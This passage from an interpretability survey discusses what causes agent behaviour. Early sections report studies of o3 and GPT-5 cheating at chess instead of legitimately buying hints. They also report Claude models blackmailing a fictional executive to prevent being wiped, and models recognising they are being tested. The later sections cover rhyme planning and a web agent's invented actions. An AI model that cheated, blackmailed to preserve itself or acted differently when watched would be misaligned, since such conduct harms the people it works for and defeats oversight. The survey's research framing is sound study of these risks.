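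The agent could also try to win legitimately by using points to buy hints that gave the best move. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss took away 1. As hints required more points, all three models bought fewer of them and cheated more. When a hint required 11 points, a win with one hint gave −1, the same as losing, and the models almost never bought one. Several weaker models often did, which suggests they weren't weighing the points at all.

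To find out which actions mattered, Gerson and Aditya reran o3 20 times from just before each action and 20 times from just after it, and compared an average result m:

$$\text{effect}(A_i)=\mathbb{E}[m\mid A_0,\dots,A_i]-\mathbb{E}[m\mid A_0,\dots,A_{i-1}]$$

Here m is the number of runs in which the agent bought a hint, divided by the number in which it bought a hint or cheated. In the runs where o3 cheated, the most influential action was trying to read its opponent's source code. In the runs where it bought a hint, the largest effects came when o3 went straight to the practice game instead, and in one such case m rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 over several actions.

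The attempt to read the code always failed with an error message, so it can't have encouraged cheating by revealing a weakness. An action also includes the reasoning that led to it, and in one case o3's summary mentioned wanting to avoid hints to maximise its score. That thought might have led both to the attempt and to the later cheating. Resampling whole actions can't separate the effect of the attempt from the effect of the thought.

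The study examined only four o3 runs this way, and a ratio of 0.5 estimated from 20 reruns has a standard error of at least 0.11. For GPT-5, the researchers found no clear pattern. One of its actions, importing the hint program directly to avoid paying, received a high score, but GPT-5 never repeated it in 20 reruns. Such an action may be decisive in one run but explain little about how the model usually behaves.

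Gerson and Aditya's other experiments suggest a problem for studies that change an agent's situation by editing its prompt. Both models cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. When o3 was just told that it had lost or won, instead of having it play, the difference mostly disappeared.

Gerson and Aditya distinguish claims about which steps led to cheating from claims about the model's motives, and they make only the first kind. The same distinction applies to the blackmail results.

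### A motive that nobody wrote down

When a sentence about survival is removed and the agent is rerun, the emails about the 5 p.m. wipe are still in the prompt. An agent could form the aim of preventing the wipe while reading them, and that aim could shape its plan whether or not it ever wrote "my primary goal is survival". The plan sentences often include the aim themselves. A typical one proposes to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe. The experiment shows that declaring survival important adds almost nothing to such a plan, but an agent may still have made the plan in order to survive.

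Macar and colleagues call their result a "null finding" and say it isn't definitive evidence about self-preservation. They still consider it suggestive, because a model that reasons through a complex situation may have to write its goals down to use them. METR's experiments with difficult hints support the general idea. But it is unclear how much the model needs to write in this scenario, since the emails supply the deadline, the affair and the name of the person to threaten.

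Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives direct evidence that something inside a model can change its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with various emotions and identified a direction in its activations for each emotion. An early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of runs across scenarios like Alex's. Steering it towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. In programming tasks with impossible requirements, steering towards "desperate" also made the model cheat more, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

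*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) disputes that the steered direction represents desperation. It argues that amplifying desperation should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. The objection is reasonable, though the steering still changed how often the model cheated, and a reader of the reasoning might not have noticed anything unusual. But artificial steering doesn't show that an unwritten motive influenced the model in the ordinary blackmail runs, let alone that the motive was survival.

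Beliefs that a model doesn't write down may also matter. VentureBeat reported that Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it thought it was being tested. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed in this evaluation. Anthropic attributes this to better safety training, and one of its experiments suggests that including written reasons in training examples helps. Examples of good behaviour alone lowered an average misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, while examples that also discussed values and ethics lowered it to 3%.

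But newer models may also recognise the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. In some runs where Claude chose not to blackmail and wrote nothing about being in a test, the translation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The translations can be wrong and sometimes contain made-up details. When researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, an investigator using the method identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without it.

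### Telling the two readings apart

One approach is to change what the agent stands to gain or lose. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* varied the audit probability stated to three models from 0 to 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. This suggests that the agents respond to the prospect of getting caught, though a likely audit may also signal stronger disapproval from the company. The result doesn't show what the agents were trying to achieve. To test that, researchers could change the emails so that blackmail can't stop the wipe, or so that Johnson is about to wipe another system instead of Alex.

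Reading several related runs also helps. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, judge why a model acted by looking at what it seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors and never wrote that this was fraud. In a similar run, it noticed that the figures would mislead investors and refused. So the model could recognise the problem, but we don't know whether it did in the first run.

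The transplant method from the hint experiment offers a more direct test. Researchers could take reasoning that leads to blackmail, remove the statements about survival, and copy it piece by piece into two prompts, one with the emails about the wipe and one in which Alex is safe. The reasoning would need some editing to make sense in the second prompt. If blackmail were about equally common in both, the written plan would mostly account for it by that point. If blackmail were much more common under the threat, the threat would be influencing Alex in a way that the copied text didn't capture.

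Researchers with access to the model's activations could then look for an internal representation of the threat to Alex and suppress it, leaving the emails and the reasoning unchanged. If the agent stopped blackmailing but could still plan equally complicated emails for other purposes, that would be good evidence of an unwritten motive. If the blackmail continued, such a motive could still be represented somewhere the researchers hadn't looked.

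## Rhyming couplets: planning inside language models

Researchers have already run experiments of this kind on a much smaller unwritten aim, the word that will end a line of verse. If a language model completing a rhyming couplet has chosen its rhyme word before it starts the second line, that choice exists only in its activations. Researchers can look for it there, suppress it, and see whether the line changes.

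### Why couplets are a good test

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing a rhyme first and writing a line that leads to it. Improvisation was the natural guess because language models produce one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

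Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Scoring the words of the prompt for their influence on "rabbit" would probably give high scores to "grab it", because it rhymes, and to "carrot", because it is related in meaning. Those scores would be right whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it, so we can't use them to determine which it did.

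Couplets are also convenient. Researchers know in advance where the planned word has to appear, and a pronouncing dictionary can check the rhyme automatically.

### How to build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons then processes whatever has arrived at each token. Ameisen and colleagues considered single neurons a poor unit of explanation, because many respond to several unrelated things. Their method has five steps:

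1. Train a second network to imitate the neuron blocks. Its units are mostly inactive, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers call these units "features", but they are inside the model, unlike the input features in a loan application. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them, with about 235 active at each token.
2. Run the model on one prompt, with the internal features in place of the neuron blocks. Keep the attention exactly as it was in the original run. Wherever the imitation falls short, add an "error node" to make up the difference, so that the result matches the original model on this prompt.
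3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the weak contributions and group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress or add features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

The calculation in step 3 is simple:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, w is the weight of its connection to the target t, and h_t is the target's total input. In an example with invented numbers, a feature for the sound "-it" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0 to the "rabbit" feature. A "carrot" feature contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and an error node contributes 0.6. The graph shows each of these contributions to the total input of 3.5.

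### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

When Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" backwards, much of the path led to the line break, a separate token that comes before the second line. Features for the rhyme sound were active at the end of "grab it". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the "rabbit" features later made the model more likely to write that word.

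They then edited these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This edit raised the probability of "green" as the last word when they made it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.

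The candidate word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons, which promoted the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line too.

To test how general this was, the researchers added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads sensibly to its last word. After a line about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which is less convincing. One published success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may partly represent the animal as well as the word.

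Adding "green" shows that the model can write towards a word represented at the line break, but the model would not have chosen that word itself. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about ordinary behaviour, because that feature was already active. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their 30 million features may not include the right word.

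### Still a form of attribution

Like SHAP, an attribution graph scores each part's contribution, but the parts include steps inside the model. The scores for one target add up to its total input. They don't need to be averaged over orders, as Shapley values do, because every term in a plain sum adds the same amount in any order. To follow influence over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues add up all the paths through the graph, using the same formula that Walker and Ewetz applied to pieces of written reasoning.

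The graph's main advantage is that it can include mediators. Attribution scores for the prompt would divide the credit for "rabbit" among the words of the first line. The graph, by contrast, shows a candidate word between the first line and the second, and researchers can edit that candidate without changing the prompt.

Attribution is also limited because each graph explains only one token on one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, compare the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. The result also depends on which parts researchers choose to analyse, just as SHAP depends on a convention for unknown features. When a model builds up a concept over several layers, the imitation network may compress those layers'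 work into one step that the original model doesn't take.

The graph's largest omission is why the model attends to particular tokens. Step 2 keeps the attention of the original run, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on which tokens the model attended to.

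The graphs also miss some of the neuron blocks' work. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the imitation had a normalised error of 21.7%, which the graphs represent with error nodes that nobody can interpret. On some prompts, almost everything of interest is hidden in these nodes. By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features, even when the explanation is that something switched a feature off. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the poem is one of the successes they chose to present.

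### Larger models plan more, but not in every task

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers turned to open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built similar graphs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with a much shorter plan, in which a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

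The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14B (14-billion-parameter) model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. Features for the planned word were active before the models wrote the article. Switching these features off made the successful models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five helped models that had failed, including the 4B and 8B models, to choose it. Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models chose by default.

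The small models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task with subtraction, they computed the number of dogs left but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of its second lines with them. For the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit behind this looks more like improvisation:

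- The model starts the second line with little sign of a planned ending.
- A few words before the end, features for "near the end of a line" become active.
- The model then directs its attention back to the end of the first line and retrieves the sound "-ayed".
- That sound raises the probability of words such as "laid".

Since a graph doesn't explain attention, the researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the near-the-end features at the start of the line, models rhymed more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they reversed those features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

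They also replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with the sound from another couplet. The 14B model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below its normal rate of 60%. But the words leading up to the rhyme had not adapted to it. The researchers removed the last word from both the model's original line and the line it had written for the new sound, then had the model choose that word again with the new sound still in place. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line.

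In a few of the 14B model's couplets, though, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active just before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to the beginnings of children's stories sometimes led to phrases that suited the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". So the larger Qwen-3 models may plan a short phrase, but Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that they plan a whole line.

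### Information at the line break that most models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations at different tokens. If the model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break, a probe there should do better than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, this gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1B parameters to 0.38 at 27B. The largest Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models also had a clear gap, while the gap in their smaller versions was indistinguishable from zero.

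To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fear" and copied its activations into a run where the line ended in "fright". If the model then finished with "and hoped that someone would appear", the copied activations had determined the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme changed in this way when they copied all layers at one token, over 100 continuations per cell:

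| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27B Gemma model used the information at the line break to choose its rhyme. In the other models, the information the probe detected there made almost no difference to the rhyme. Size alone can't explain this, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

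In the 27B model, the rhyme's influence moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. Copying the output of these five heads alone changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing everything at the line break in one layer changed it at most 63% of the time. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and results varied a lot between pairs.

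Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used steering on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They took the average activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at a single token:

$$v=1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}})$$

Adding v at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It didn't work in Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama is nearly the same size as Gemma 2 9B. Both of these models have an internal feature that responds to words rhyming with "night", and its activity fits this difference. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the rhyme is already complete. In Llama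 3.1 8B, the corresponding feature is no more active at the line break than on words with other rhymes.

Even Gemma 3 27B can draw the rhyme from both the line break and the last word of the first line. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to just one of these, the model still rhymed well, but blocking both made its rhyming much worse. Similarly, when a fact appears twice in an agent's history, removing one copy may have little effect because the agent can still use the other.

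### What counts as planning

Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models and begins at about 1B parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that it is only beginning to appear at 14B. Both papers require that a model represent what is coming ("forward planning") and that this representation affect the words before it ("backward planning"), so they mostly disagree about what satisfies each requirement.

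Maar and colleagues allow a planning representation to encode any property of the future word, including its sound, while Hanna and Ameisen require it to cause one specific word or concept. A rhyme sound is a weak kind of plan, especially when it is encoded at the last word of the first line. The model has just read "fright", so its activations there unsurprisingly encode how "fright" sounds, and changing them may have much the same effect as changing the word in the prompt. The line break has no sound, so a rhyme stored there is better evidence of preparation, though the model could still have copied the sound of "fright" without choosing a word to rhyme with it.

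Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models towards particular words. Steering between "night" and "light" at the line break changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering towards whole groups of rhymes. They suggest that models may become able to choose a specific word in advance as they get larger.

The two papers also test backward planning differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final rhyme, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model supply the last word. All the models produced the right rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the normal rate, even though the topic of the first line had not changed. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model still had other information about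 the rhyme, which probably made the influence of the second line's own words harder to detect. They acknowledge that their automatic search missed many rhyme features, so their edits may have been incomplete.

The results may be compatible if most of the preparation happens in the last few words. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B away from "every trick", and it ended the line with "sun and rain". "Sun and" makes "rain" easy to guess, but a model could write those two words without planning the line from the start. In the same model, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect in four examples, and they usually mattered towards the end of the line.

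| Result | Stored sound affects the rhyme | Specific word chosen in advance | Earlier words adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets (Lindsey and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in about half of the poems | Yes, across the line |
| Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, steering (Maar and colleagues) | Yes, at the last word and line break | Partly | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steering (Maar and colleagues) | Yes, at the last word only | Not reported | Yes |
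| Gemma 3 27B, patching (Ma and Rui) | Yes, at the last word and line break | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen-3 14B, couplets (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes | Rarely | Only in short phrases |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" (Hanna and Ameisen) | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, by one word |

A successful probe alone meets none of these criteria. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its future output even though writing that sequence takes no planning. They also trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. For Llama 3 8B, the probes' F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. But when they copied in activations from a story with a different animal, no model switched to that animal in more than 10% of cases.

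### From one line to an agent's run

The rhyming word in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. An agent's plan may have to cover dozens of actions and thousands of tokens, and change when a tool fails or a customer objects. None of the couplet studies tests whether a plan survives new information. An agent's plan also usually has no fixed place where its result must appear and no dictionary of acceptable results.

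An unwritten plan could still last beyond one line. When a model processes later tokens, it can use the activations from earlier ones as long as the earlier text remains in its context. In the blackmail scenario, an aim the agent formed while reading its emails could have lasted this way. But if the software replaces the history with a summary, those activations are lost, and the model has to work out its aim again from the summary.

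Agents also write down part of their plans. Once an agent has written "refund the customer", its next action may depend on that sentence, on an internal representation it formed earlier, or on both. Removing only one could have little effect, as with the two sources of the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B. Researchers would have to edit the text and the activations separately and then together.

Lindsey and colleagues give one example that involves both. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a target answer to a problem in advance, and its written reasoning looked like a calculation leading to a result. The graph showed that the model had worked out an intermediate value in that reasoning backwards from the target answer. Hanna and Ameisen could not study such cases in Qwen-3 because the models they used were too weak at complex planning tasks.

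For most agent behaviour, it isn't obvious which token to explain. A decision to cancel a booking may take hundreds of tokens, and no single one contains it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to an action, such as refusing a request, and tracing backwards from there, but they note that little work has done this. The lack of attention in these graphs would also matter more for agents. An agent with a long history has to pick out a few relevant passages, and the graphs don't explain why it relied on an old memory and not on the customer's latest message.

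The couplet results may understate how much current agents plan. During ordinary training on text, a model sees the correct next word even after a bad guess, so poor planning rarely affects its later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs encourages more planning, because the model has to continue from whatever it wrote.

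## A web agent that invents page elements: applying circuit methods to an agent

Couplets suit circuit methods because they are short and researchers can write as many nearly identical pairs as they need. Live websites offer neither advantage. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to an agent that browses such sites. They could predict a common error before the agent made it, and often correct it, but they could only partly explain it.

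### An action that isn't on the list

The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. At each step it receives a task, a simplified version of the current page, up to three of its earlier steps, and a list of available actions, such as clicking a particular link. It has to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. Each action includes a "selector", code that identifies a page element.

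In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list contained no such box. A sensible choice would have been the "Shop" link. Over 300 runs of at most ten steps each, the agent produced 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list.

"Invented" is a slightly loose word for these errors, because it would also cover an element that exists on the page but is missing from the list and, it seems, a real selector with a bracket left out. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues call a missing bracket a "surface-level" failure. In a "trajectory-level" failure, the action can be well formed, but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing. The most common pattern in this data was trajectory-level,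 with the agent aiming for a "Search", "Explore" or "Find" element that the site did not offer.

### Predicting the error

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,433 actions to tell invented actions from valid ones, and tested them on 356. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen valid action. Suppose a probe scores three errors at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two valid actions at 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair an error with a valid action, and the error scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

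Aghzal and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model has already committed to the error. But the probe may only be detecting situations where errors are likely, such as a task that calls for a search on a page without a search box. The Sokoban researchers addressed a similar concern by training a second probe on the raw board. Aghzal and colleagues report no comparable baseline, such as a classifier that uses only the length of the list.

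### Correcting the error

They then used the probe's weights as a steering direction:

$$\hat v=-\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma\rVert},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\hat v$$

Here w are the probe's weights, σ is how much each activation normally varies, h is the model's activation and α is the strength of the push. The minus sign makes the direction point towards valid actions.

| Where they steered | Strength (α) | Errors corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
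|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector | 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Start of the selector | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector | 80 | 0% | 96.9% |
| Start of the selector, list in a new format | 40 | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The best result, 85.4%, came from steering at the start of the selector. The model had already written its sentence of reasoning by then, so this result doesn't show that the early signal behind the AUC of 0.80 controls the error. Steering at the end of the prompt worked about half as well.

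If the best rates held for all the agent's actions, the share of invented ones would fall from about 33% to about 10%. That is a large effect, but the sample is small. The percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 errors being corrected, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 93% for the correction rate. There is also no comparison with random directions, which sometimes redirected the Sokoban agent.

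An action counts as corrected if it is on the list, even if it is useless for the task. Aghzal and colleagues don't report whether steered agents finished more tasks. Ordinary software could also catch every one of these errors by comparing the action with the list. So the steering is more interesting as a test of what the direction does than as a repair.

The direction corrected a smaller share of errors, 58.1%, when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a standard data format, to a numbered list (last row of the table). The probes' predictions also got worse. So the direction must partly reflect the prompt's format, although it still had some effect.

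### Looking for the responsible components

In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carried most of the information about a rhyme. Aghzal and colleagues looked for a similarly small set of components responsible for the invented page elements. They multiplied the output of one neuron block at a time by ten and, in separate tests, added noise to one attention head at a time.

Some of these changes turned valid actions into invalid ones, but not the kind the agent naturally produces. Its natural errors are tidy names for things a website might well have, whereas amplifying the block in layer 15 turned one valid selector into a string beginning "VA R-1000000000". Making the agent fail by damaging a component therefore doesn't show that the component causes its usual failures.

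They also tried to correct errors by changing several components together. ZhongXiang Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that some false statements arise when neuron blocks outweigh what attention brings in from the prompt, and that rebalancing the two can help. The best of dozens of combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of the neuron blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of errors but spoiled 2.4% of valid actions, which would lower the overall error rate by just over one percentage point. Targeting the ten heads with the largest individual effects corrected only about 4.5% of errors.

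Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. This is plausible, but the gap between 8.9% and 85.4% overstates the evidence for it, because they changed the components slightly later, at the start of the selector's value, where steering corrected at most 46.3% of errors. Tripling and halving are also crude changes, and could miss a small circuit that only a more precise change would reveal.

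### Which part of the prompt mattered

To trace the error to the input, the researchers took cases in which the invented element's name began with "Search". They added noise to the model's representation of one part of the prompt or output at a time and measured how likely "Search" remained:

| Part disrupted | Probability of "Search" |
|---|---|
| Start of the selector | 0.68 |
| Task description | 0.67 |
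| List of actions | 0.33 |

Of the three parts, the list mattered most, even though it didn't include the element the agent named. But the list is probably also the longest part, so noise in it disturbs more text. When the researchers restored the original activations in layer 27, the probability rose back by 0.36. This adds little, because layer 27 is the model's last layer and restoring it may simply restore the original output.

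The list of actions matters, but adding noise to the whole list can't show which of its properties matter. The noise disrupts the list's length, order and wording together, as well as whether it includes the one item the agent wants. In a standard experiment on factual recall, it is obvious which words to edit, because replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome.

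In the valid steps, disrupting the list changed the agent's choice only when the selector value appeared nowhere else. In half of these steps, the agent had used the same value in an earlier action and could copy it from its history. As with the fact that appeared twice in an agent's history, disrupting one copy left the other available.

So the agent relied on different inputs at different steps, even for the same kind of action. Someone who examined only first-time clicks would conclude that the agent reads the list, but from repeated clicks alone they might conclude that it ignores the list. Averaging over both kinds of click would not describe either kind accurately.

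### Runs that can't be matched

Activation patching works best with two runs that differ in one respect, like the first lines ending in "fear" and "fright". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results depend on how researchers choose the paired prompts. In the web data, a valid action and an invented one usually come from different sites, tasks and histories, so copying activations between them mixes all of these differences.

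Aghzal and colleagues tried to create better pairs by removing the agent's chosen valid action from the list and running the model again. The model invented an action in only 38% of cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs just 28% of the time, and only about half of the words on the two pages overlapped.

The drift rules out comparing later steps, but not the first. At the first step, the 38% are pairs of prompts that differ by a single list entry, so researchers could patch between them. This would answer the narrower question of what the agent does when its preferred option disappears. The paper doesn't report trying this.

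Runs can also be too similar. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes an agent in a small grid that reaches a fork with two routes. Runs that take different routes have the same input at the fork and therefore identical activations, so subtracting one run's activations from the other's gives zero. A standard steering method based on such differences left the probability of the top route at 0.40, compared with 0.43 without steering. Steering with a direction computed from the desired behaviour raised it to 0.82.

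### When the agent decides

An attribution graph explains one token, which is enough if the model makes its decision at that token. The web agent's error seems to develop over a longer span of tokens. The probes could partly predict the error at the end of the prompt, and predicted it better once the model had begun writing the action. When the researchers translated the activations at the selector's value into words, layer by layer, the later layers converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". Layer 24 often gave the Chinese word for "search" before the English one appeared. The model may represent the idea of searching before it selects a word for it.

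Other agents show a similar mixture of early and late decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, probes used a model's activations from before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.90. The researchers computed a steering direction from these early activations and added it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and whether it encouraged or discouraged tool calls, while a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for a song when the only tool was a volume control, and the steered model set the volume to 100.

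In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid puzzle at many points and made it choose a move each time. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. A decision that is partly predictable from the start can therefore still change several times.

Aghzal and colleagues point out in the earlier version of their paper that the cause may also lie several steps before the error appears, and that part of it may lie outside the model. If a website changes overnight, the same internal computation can succeed one day and fail the next. Their experiments test neither possibility.

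### A dictionary made from ordinary text

Researchers often interpret activations with a dictionary of internal features, like the one used for the attribution graphs of couplets. Aghzal and colleagues used an existing dictionary for Qwen with 131,072 features. The ten features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted words with no visible connection to the error. They suggest that a dictionary learned from ordinary text may lack concepts that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal.

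That may be right, but they looked only at the last layer, while their best steering direction came from layer 17. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) had more success with a dictionary whose entries describe agent behaviour, such as "ineffective backtracking after failed object placement". It uses these entries to break a steering direction down into the behaviours it strengthens or suppresses.

### Steering directions from other agents' runs

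The web study steers single actions. Other researchers have used successful and failed runs to steer agents through whole tasks, with much smaller gains.

Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) begin *From Actions to Understanding* with a household agent that invents a drawer halfway through a search for a toilet roll. They judged each step by continuing the run from it many times and averaging the results. In a simulated science lab, probes distinguished good steps from bad ones with up to 100% accuracy, but steering at the third step raised performance by only 1.1%. The labelling method leaves out ambiguous steps, which makes the classification easier. The test sets also look small, since every accuracy figure for the household tasks is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples.

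In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) fed written records of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs through three smaller models and compared the resulting activations. To reduce the matching problem, they paired similar moments from successful and failed runs of the same task. Steering raised the smaller models' scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, by 5.6 to 6.7 percentage points, or five or six tasks per model. But the steering directions came from runs on the same collection of tasks, so we don't know whether they would help with new tasks. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) reports gains of 2% to 7% from TACT, a method meant to reduce overthinking and hasty action.

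These gains aren't directly comparable with the 85.4%, because correcting one action rarely determines whether a whole task succeeds. Steering can also spoil valid actions. If it spoils 7% of them, a run of ten valid actions has about an even chance of losing at least one. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered its score by an average of up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for another. Steering only the runs that are going wrong would avoid this, but the best detector of failing runs had an AUC of 0.73.

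Knowing when a run starts to go wrong would also help. *RoboIRS* (2026), which steers robots, labels a failed run as failing only from the moment the robot's hand leaves the region that successful runs pass through. A website has no obvious equivalent of that region.

### Why correcting an error doesn't explain it

Okcu and colleagues show that researchers can predict something about a decision without being able to control it. They could read from the activations how settled the model was on a move, but steering it towards a chosen move succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same as with a random direction. Adding to the model's reasoning a sentence that called its second choice correct worked far better. This changed the preferred move in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. Part of the gap between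 prediction and control may arise because knowing how settled a model is doesn't tell us which move it has settled on.

The web agent presents a different problem, because Aghzal and colleagues could both predict and correct its errors. But a direction that moves the agent back to the list doesn't explain why the agent invented a search box on this page and not on the previous one, or how a developer could redesign the list to prevent the error.

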